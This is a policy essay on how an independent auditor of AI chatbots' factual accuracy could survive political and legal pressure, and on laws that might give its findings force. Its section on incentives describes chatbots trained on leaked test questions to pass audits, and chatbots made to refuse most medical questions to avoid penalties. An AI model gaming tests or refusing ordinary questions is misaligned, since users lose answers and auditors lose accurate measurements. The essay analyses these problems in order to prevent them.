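An accusation of censorship can do harm even if it fails in court. In 2026 a US court dismissed a lawsuit that accused disinformation researchers of censorship. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026), which strongly favours the researchers, argued that the dismissal came three years too late and that the suit itself suppressed speech.

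Governments can also restrict travel. In December 2025 the US State Department told consulates to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or similar fields, and to refuse those it considered complicit in censoring Americans. Later that month it barred five Europeans, including the head of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British organisation that rates news sites. The department argued that foreigners who press American platforms to suppress lawful speech have no right to enter the country. Jacobson reported that Nina Jankowicz, who briefly led a US government board on disinformation, condemned the visa denials at the fact-checkers' 2026 conference. For an auditor, the greatest danger is probably to foreign employees who already live in the United States, because they may hesitate to sign a report if they could lose their visas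 over it.

Faktoje, an Albanian fact-checker and Meta's partner in the country, chose to publish its financial statements, and in October 2026 several Albanian outlets used them to question its independence. Metaj asked in *Kush financoi dy apartamentet dhe investimet mbi 1 milion euro të Faktoje.al* who had paid for Faktoje's investments and the two apartments it bought in 2024, and put its contributions at about €1.4 million over five years. Faktoje linked the attacks to its work for Meta and its recent checks of misleading stories about protesters.

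Readers may reasonably ask why a nonprofit owns apartments, and the answer may be mundane, such as saving rent or keeping a reserve. EFCSN's *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026) condemned the articles as a coordinated campaign that stripped the figures of context, but it did not provide that context for the apartments. EFCSN is also defending its own member, so its statement is unlikely to persuade a doubtful reader. After earlier attacks, SafeJournalists' *Faktoje in the Crossfire* had advised Faktoje to publish regular reports with detailed data.

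The accuracy auditor in the sample budget would be an easy target for similar articles because it would have $5.5 million in reserves after five years. It should publish its reserve policy before it saves anything, and explain each large asset in a sentence beside the figure.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites to advertisers that want to avoid unreliable ones. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts "to censor the speech of conservative and independent media", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. In May 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's methods, ratings, customers and communications going back to 2018. NewsGuard produced more than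 41,000 pages, and in February 2026 it sued the FTC, alleging retaliation against its journalism.

*Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, written by Ferguson, gives the FTC's side. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers had illegally agreed to withhold money from certain outlets, and NewsGuard was one of 17 organisations with outstanding demands. FTC staff had met NewsGuard's lawyers at least ten times and narrowed the request. NewsGuard put its legal costs at more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation, but Ferguson replied that every investigation costs its target money. An agreement among competitors to boycott a publisher can break competition law, whatever the publisher's politics. But in writing the order, Ferguson also had to decide whether his own earlier statements showed a motive to retaliate.

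In April 2026 the advertising companies Dentsu, WPP and Publicis settled with the FTC, agreeing not to direct clients' spending based on views about news outlets' accuracy or journalistic standards unless the client explicitly asks. The FTC (2026) described its action as stopping collusion, and then dropped its demand for NewsGuard's documents. NewsGuard argued that the settlement made matters worse, since an earlier merger condition had already effectively stopped another large agency, Omnicom, from using its ratings. The FTC could now reduce NewsGuard's sales by restricting agencies, without needing anything from NewsGuard itself.

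A judge refused to block the FTC's measures because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. Appeal judges also questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about harm in October, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, had more success against a similar demand. It persuaded a judge that the FTC was probably retaliating for the group's report on advertisements beside antisemitic posts on X. The D.C. Circuit then voted two to one to keep the demand blocked (*Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2025).

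Ferguson treated NewsGuard's continued publishing as evidence that the demand had not chilled its speech. An auditor that keeps publishing during an investigation may therefore weaken its own case. From the first day, it should record, with dates, the staff hours lost, projects postponed, and partners or job applicants who withdraw.

### Are fact-checkers biased, and do they censor?

Critics who accuse fact-checkers of bias rely partly on the fact-checkers' own mistakes. In 2020 PolitiFact gave its harshest rating to a claim that the COVID-19 virus was made in a laboratory, then withdrew the check in 2021 because the question was more disputed than it had acknowledged. In a 2019 Pew survey, 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers tended to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats. Mark Zuckerberg gave political bias as a reason for ending Meta's American fact-checking programme.

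A few bad checks do not show a general slant. Public distrust does not show one either, since people may distrust a referee who rules against them fairly. The close agreement between fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people is better evidence, and it favours the fact-checkers. But both rated the same articles, so their agreement cannot show whether fact-checkers choose their targets fairly. Angie Drobnic Holan, the IFCN's director, replied that critics had accused fact-checkers of bias even when the fact-checkers made every effort to be fair, but that effort is weak evidence that the results were fair.

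On censorship, the critics are right that fact-checking can affect what people see. In October 2020 Facebook reduced the spread of a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop while it waited for fact-checkers to review it. Zuckerberg later wrote that Facebook should not have done so. Facebook made the decision, but the fact-checking programme gave it a reason to act.

In *From moderation to chaos*, Cazzamatta examined the charge that fact-checkers censor speech, using 30 interviews and 2,053 articles by 16 of Meta's fact-checking partners in eight European and Latin American countries. The fact-checkers never had the power to remove posts, and only about 30% of the content they checked later disappeared. The rest stayed online, often without a label. This refutes the claim that fact-checkers deleted posts themselves, but it does not settle whether they helped a platform restrict speech,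 because 30% is a substantial share and a post can stay online while few people see it. The study also leaves out the United States, where critics make the accusation most forcefully.

An accuracy auditor grades companies' products and has no part in removing anyone's posts, which weakens the charge of censorship. Yet if developers change their chatbots to match its answer key, the auditor could influence what millions of people read. It should therefore never ask a company to delete an answer or block a topic, and should let each company decide how to correct an error.

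### When a government defines truth

President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models not to manipulate answers in favour of what the order calls dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

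An accuracy auditor could adopt the order's truth-seeking principle almost unchanged. The order also responded to a real failure, since Google's Gemini had produced pictures of historical figures with the wrong race or sex. But it lists unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI concepts. Researchers have studied discrimination by sending employers matching CVs under different names and counting the replies. An official could call a chatbot's answer ideological even if it reported those experiments correctly.

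In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Its guidance relied largely on documents from vendors and complaints from users, and set no maximum error rate. Under the order, a vendor that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its product. The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public, and supporters can fairly say that any buyer may specify what it wants. However, a company that does not want to maintain two versions may give everyone the one that satisfies the government. China's rules apply directly to public products and require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values".

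A government could pressure an auditor by hiring it to certify that models are neutral. The auditor would then have to rule on which ideas are dogma, which can't be checked against an answer key. It should offer to report error rates and decline the rest of the job. A government could also declare the auditor ideological and forbid agencies to use its findings, much as the FTC's settlement limits advertising companies' use of ratings.

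Governments can also influence an audit less conspicuously, by changing an official source that the auditor uses. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revised its website, which had rejected a link between vaccines and autism, to claim that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based statement. An auditor that relied on the agency as its authority would have had to start marking correct answers wrong. For scientific questions, the answer key should cite the underlying studies and at least two expert bodies that answer to different governments.

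### Redirecting state institutes

A government that owns a testing body can change its work without passing a new law, as Britain and the United States both did in 2025. In February Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and CAISI's new tasks included resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

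That September, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did when asked the same questions. This is useful work on factual reliability, but because the test covered only one foreign government's narratives, it could not show whether any model repeats falsehoods that suit the US government.

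Elected governments are entitled to set priorities for the bodies they fund, and narrowing a body's remit doesn't have to end all its other work. The British institute, for example, still studied how chatbots affect voters' knowledge after its remit narrowed. But an accuracy auditor needs firmer protection, because the government will often have an interest in the answers the auditor grades.

### Comparing the defences

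| Defence | Cost in speed or openness | Pressure it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Independence set by statute | Passing a law can take years | A later law, or loyal appointees |
| Seats in several countries | Reports need legal advice in each country | Visa bans, and demands from any country where it has staff or assets |
| Politically mixed panels | Grading takes longer, and more people see held-out questions | Lawsuits, and critics who reject every unwelcome finding |
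| Legal reserve and insurance | Lawyers must read reports first and may cut risky sentences | Harassment, and orders aimed at users of the findings |
| Disclosure with safety exceptions | Readers cannot check what the auditor withholds | Distortion of what it publishes, and legal demands for the rest |

A statute can fix the auditor's mandate, budget and leaders' terms, so that a minister cannot change them by announcement. The FTC shows the limits of this protection. Congress gave it five seats, no more than three of them for one party, and allowed a president to remove members only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed its two Democrats in March 2025 anyway. When the commission rejected NewsGuard's petition a year later, it had two members, both Republicans.

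Separate legal bodies in two or three countries, each with a copy of the saved answers and the right to publish, would stop any one government from suppressing a report everywhere. They would not protect the auditor from foreign investigations. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, sent a demand for records to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organization.

Politically mixed panels can catch slanted questions before critics do, especially if the auditor publishes dissents, but they will probably not protect it from political attacks. Critics accused NewsGuard of favouring the left even though one of its two founders is a former publisher of the Wall Street Journal, whose opinion pages are conservative.

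A new auditor needs its legal reserve most early on, when the reserve is smallest. The FTC's demand to NewsGuard lasted almost 11 months. If lawyers for a similar case cost $100,000 a month, the bill would be about $1.1 million. The sample auditor could pay this from its full legal reserve of $2 million, but after one year it would have saved only $400,000, enough for four months. It should buy insurance before publishing its first report and check that the policy covers both defamation and government investigations, since many policies for publishers focus on defamation.

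Companies may sue over how the auditor collected its evidence. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for gathering posts in breach of its terms of service. A judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism. An auditor should have a lawyer read each chatbot's terms before testing, particularly any ban on automated questions, and should preferably be based where judges can quickly dismiss suits meant to silence critics.

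Safety exceptions to disclosure should cover graders' names, home addresses and little else. Funders should remain public, because an anonymous donor would reinforce critics' suspicions. The auditor can let an outside inspector check the withheld details, but a court may still order it to hand them over. The FTC asked NewsGuard to identify employees going back to 2018. An auditor can store grades under code numbers and delete the list matching codes to names on a preset schedule, after appeals and inspections are over. It must suspend deletions as soon as it expects a legal demand, or it may be destroying evidence.

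An auditor needs a separate plan for harassment. In the IFCN's survey, 44.5% of organisations had no formal policy on it. The Reuters Institute, drawing on the experience of fact-checkers in five countries, advises newsrooms to expect accusations of censorship and agree beforehand on how to handle abuse. An auditor should likewise decide in advance who answers threats, who pays for security, and when a grader may stop working on a subject without giving a reason.

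## Giving the findings consequences

An accuracy auditor that survives lawsuits and political attacks may still find that nobody acts on its reports. A bad finding can have five kinds of consequence, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Consequence | Who acts | What the company may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Journalists and users | Reputation and some customers |
| Buyers' requirements | Hospitals, councils and businesses | Contracts |
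| Insurance terms | Insurers | Affordable cover, or any cover |
| Evidence in court | Judges and juries | A lawsuit |
| Legal duty | Regulators | Fines, or permission to sell the product |

The order can change from case to case, since losing a large government contract may cost a company more than a fine. The auditor controls only publicity and depends on others to impose the other consequences.

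### Does publicity work?

The best-known evidence comes from Gender Shades, a 2018 study that tested how accurately software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, and the study named the companies. All three released new versions within seven months.

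Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the new versions on the same photographs. They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | Named in the first study? | First study | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
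| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

This suggests that naming a company can make it improve its product, but it isn't proof. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have improved too, from a worse start. The named companies could also have tuned their software to the test, since it used the same photographs both times. Still, Amazon and Kairos could read about their rivals' failures, and their error rates remained high. An accuracy auditor should therefore name every major product rather than expect criticism of one company to improve the others.

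The BBC's results for AI answers about news also improved between its first study and the later EBU round, but this is much weaker evidence that publicity leads companies to improve their products. Both rounds named all four products, so there was no unnamed group to compare them with. The companies were releasing new models anyway, and the BBC had changed which versions it tested.

An accuracy auditor could measure the effect of publishing AI systems' wrong answers. Suppose it publishes them for a random tenth of its topics, then asks new questions on every topic in the next round. If the error rate falls from 16% to 9% on the published topics and to 13% on the others, publishing the details probably explains the extra four points. The gap would also suggest that companies were fixing the published topics first. A tenth of the topics gives only about 220 questions, so the auditor would need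 to combine several products and rounds to be confident of such a gap.

### How older bodies gain force through others

In countries where Meta still pays for fact-checking, fact-checkers rate posts and Meta decides what to do about them. It may label false posts and show them to fewer people, and it can stop pages that repeatedly share them from earning money. When Meta closed its American programme, fact-checkers' verdicts there lost this effect, although the quality of their work had not changed. An auditor whose findings matter only because one company acts on them could lose its influence just as quickly.

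Cochrane's influence is more secure because many separate panels use its reviews to write medical guidelines. A panel considers a treatment's cost and patients' preferences as well as the evidence, then recommends what doctors should do. Health services may use a guideline to decide what to pay for, and a court may use it to judge whether a doctor was careful. An accuracy auditor could similarly publish the error rate and leave a health service to decide whether 3% is acceptable for questions about opening hours but too high for drug doses.

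Standards bodies gain force when a law cites their work. In 2008, the US Congress made a private toy safety standard mandatory. European technical standards can also help a company show that it complies with the law. But once a law cites a standard, every company the standard affects has more reason to try to weaken the next edition.

Buyers are the most promising partners for a new accuracy auditor. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. These organisations need to know how a product performs in their own setting. A hospital could require that its chatbot get no more than 1% of drug-dose questions wrong, have the auditor test the hospital's version twice a year, and reserve the right to end the contract if the chatbot fails. People who use a free chatbot can't negotiate such terms,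 though they may benefit if the company makes the same improvements for everyone.

Insurers can use an error rate to set premiums. Suppose a medical chatbot gives a million answers a year, 2% are wrong, and one wrong answer in 100,000 leads to a successful claim of $500,000. The expected cost of claims is $100,000 a year (20,000 ÷ 100,000 × $500,000). Halving the error rate would save $50,000, and the insurer could take part of that off the premium. The calculation depends heavily on how often wrong answers lead to claims, which nobody yet knows well.

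### What the law requires in late 2026

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, lets the state designate AI auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set the criteria by 1 January 2028, including technical skill and freedom from control by the assessed company. Hiring an IVO is voluntary, and IVOs may charge the companies they assess market rates as long as payment doesn't depend on the result.

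An earlier draft of the law came closer to covering factual reliability. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version, describes standards for "safety, efficacy, reliability, and security". The final law refers instead to assessing "risks". A false medical answer is surely a risk, so the agency could designate an accuracy auditor, but it isn't required to.

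The companion law, AB 1405, bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from January 2029 unless they have joined a public register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Registered auditors must not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and anyone can report their misconduct to the state. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Testing a public chatbot from outside probably doesn't count, but an accuracy auditor that also checked legal compliance would have to register.

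Connecticut's HB 5222 creates a pilot programme that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. OLR (2026), the research office of the state legislature, explains that up to five organisations may verify AI models. Companies take part voluntarily. Each verifier proposes the harms it will examine, the acceptable level of risk and how to measure it. An accuracy auditor could therefore apply to verify that a model rarely gives dangerous medical answers, using the model's error rate as the measure.

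A verified company in Connecticut gets what Fathom calls "evidentiary support" in court. The company can use its verification only when a private party, not the state, sues over personal injury or property damage, and only for a harm that the verification covered. The company loses this support if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. The provision probably wouldn't apply to a lawsuit by someone who lost money by following wrong tax advice.

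From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an independent audit every year of developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with permitted redactions.

The audit required by Illinois law checks how a company manages catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. If a chatbot's wrong drug doses injured 1,000 people one at a time, the law would not cover those injuries. The penalties are also modest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety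 Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the audit.

Two federal proposals would also require audits for catastrophic risks, every six months. Neither was law when Kalkar and colleagues compiled their list in October 2026. The draft Great American AI Act would override some state laws and have CAISI license the verifiers. The FRONTIER AI Act would have the Commerce Department license them.

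The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice published in July 2025 is a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators after an early search. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help train more of them. The code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which includes large-scale distortion of people's beliefs but not ordinary mistakes.

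| Measure | Voluntary? | Whom it binds | Does it reach factual accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Yes, for AI companies and auditors | The state agency and designated IVOs | Possibly, as a risk |
| California AB 1405 | No, for covered audits | AI auditors | Only if state law requires controls on accuracy |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Yes | Approved verifiers and companies that join | Yes, if a verifier proposes it |
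| Illinois SB 315 | No | Large frontier developers | No, only catastrophic risk |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | No | Large frontier developers | No, only catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | No | Very large frontier developers | No, only catastrophic risk |
| EU code of practice | Yes, but the AI Act's duties are compulsory | Signatories with the most powerful models | No, except as part of a systemic risk |

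An accuracy auditor therefore can't rely on any of these laws to give its findings consequences. Connecticut's pilot offers the clearest opportunity, because the verifier can choose which harm it examines.

### Should an audit protect a company in court?

Companies with the worst products have the least reason to join a voluntary audit. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes a "gold standard" seal as a reward for companies that pass. It adds that a state could offer them "legal certainty or tort protection" (tort law lets injured people sue for damages).

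The first version of SB 813 would have let a company defeat an injury claim by proving that a state-designated private body had certified its product at the time, unless the company's misconduct was intentional. There is a reasonable case for this protection. A careful company would know in advance what courts expected of it, instead of waiting for juries to decide one case at a time. If many more companies accepted audits as a result, fewer people might be injured.

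The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) set out the case against giving companies immunity from lawsuits. The risk of being sued makes companies careful, and immunity removes that risk and leaves injured people to bear their own losses. The bill also set no threshold for a certifier's independence and let certifiers audit their own independence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, named itself as one of the few organisations qualified to become a certifier, so it had an interest in the outcome even though it takes no money from corporations.

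The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned lawmakers against deciding too early who certifies that companies are acting in good faith. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill despite the protection it offered companies, as did lawyers who represent consumers.

The bill stalled in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom would try again with a different type of legal protection. Under the law that passed in 2026, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. American courts generally treat compliance with a product safety rule similarly.

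This weaker protection suits factual reliability much better. Suppose a chatbot answers 98% of medical questions correctly, but its maker ignores 50 complaints about one dangerous dose. A good audit result is some evidence that the company was careful in general, but it doesn't excuse ignoring the complaints, because average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular mistake was negligent.

The California wording is flawed, however, because it makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant whatever the audit found. A court will presumably ask about the result, but a better law would state that either side may use it, so that injured users could rely on a bad finding just as companies rely on a good one.

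The federal Great American AI Act draft would protect the verifiers as well, by making them immune from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. This would protect an auditor from a company that sues to silence it, but it would also protect an auditor that carelessly approved a dangerous product. A narrower rule could block suits over findings that the auditor reached by its published method, but allow suits when it ignored that method.

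### Why stronger consequences attract more cheating

The more a good audit result is worth, the more a company can profitably spend on getting one improperly. Suppose a company expects to pay $20 million a year in claims over wrong answers. A certificate that blocked every claim would be worth up to $20 million a year, while evidence that reduced the expected payments by a tenth would be worth $2 million. The company could therefore spend ten times as much on getting the certificate, including on lobbying for a friendly board or finding a lenient certifier.

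Training to the test becomes more attractive too. Let *V* be the value of passing, *C* the cost of cheating, *P* the penalty if the auditor catches the company, and *q* the chance that it does. If a company that cheats successfully is sure to pass, cheating pays when:

(1 − *q*) × *V* > *C* + *q* × *P*

Suppose it costs $200,000 to train a chatbot on leaked questions, and a company caught doing so loses its pass and is fined $10 million. If passing is worth $1 million, the auditor needs to catch about 7% of cheats to make cheating unprofitable. If passing is worth $10 million, the auditor needs to catch 49%. An auditor whose checks are good enough for a published ranking may therefore not be ready to decide who can sell a product.

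A company can also comply in ways that make its product worse. If it pays a fine for wrong medical answers but not for refusals, it may make its chatbot refuse most medical questions. Any limit on errors therefore needs a matching limit on refusals to answer questions that similar products answer safely.

Honest mistakes by the auditor also matter more when its findings carry penalties. Suppose the limit is 15% wrong answers and each test has a standard error of one percentage point. A product that is wrong 14% of the time will still fail about one test in six by chance. That is unfortunate if the result is a newspaper story, and much worse if it is a ban. The auditor could penalise only products that score above 17%, but one that is really wrong 16% of the time would then escape about five times in six. A larger test, or a second one before any penalty, would reduce both kinds of mistake.

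### Phasing the consequences in

California's recent history shows how hard it is to start with a legal duty. According to the Assembly committee, earlier versions of at least four bills, including SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, would have required independent AI audits. None of those requirements became law. Business groups argued that the auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards. Lawmakers can hardly require audits that nobody is qualified to perform, but few people will train as auditors until there is demand for audits.

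Starting with weak consequences gets around this problem. Each stage below creates demand for audits and produces the evidence needed for the next:

| Stage | Consequence | What the auditor must show first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published error rates without a pass mark | Outsiders can check the protocol and a sample of the marks |
| 2 | Buyers' requirements | Outside graders get the same error rates, within the margin of error, in four rounds running |
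| 3 | Insurance terms and non-conclusive evidence in court | Products that do worse in tests also cause more confirmed errors in real use |
| 4 | Legal duty to supply records and correct proven errors | Companies have a fair appeal, and a levy or endowment protects the auditor's income |
| 5 | Legal limits on errors, only for settled claims that could cause serious harm | Several products can meet the limit without refusing ordinary questions |

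Different subjects can move through the stages at different speeds. Tests of drug doses, where the facts are settled, might reach the last stage while tests of answers about masks remain at the first. The stages should also be reversible. If outsiders can no longer reproduce the marks, or many questions leak, the penalties should stop until the auditor has fixed the problem, though it could keep publishing its results with a warning.

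A legislature could decide when to begin each legal stage, after a public review and with advice from the separate board that sets the pass marks. Neither the auditor nor the companies should decide when to move to a new stage, because the auditor would gain power from each one and the companies would usually prefer to wait.

Connecticut must review its pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the pilot begins. Few injury cases involving a verified product are likely to have reached a verdict by then, so the review may reveal little about whether evidence of verification helps courts. But without a deadline, companies could delay the next stage indefinitely by disputing the method. The law could instead set a date by which the legislature must vote on whether to move to the next stage, and require it to publish the evidence for its decision.
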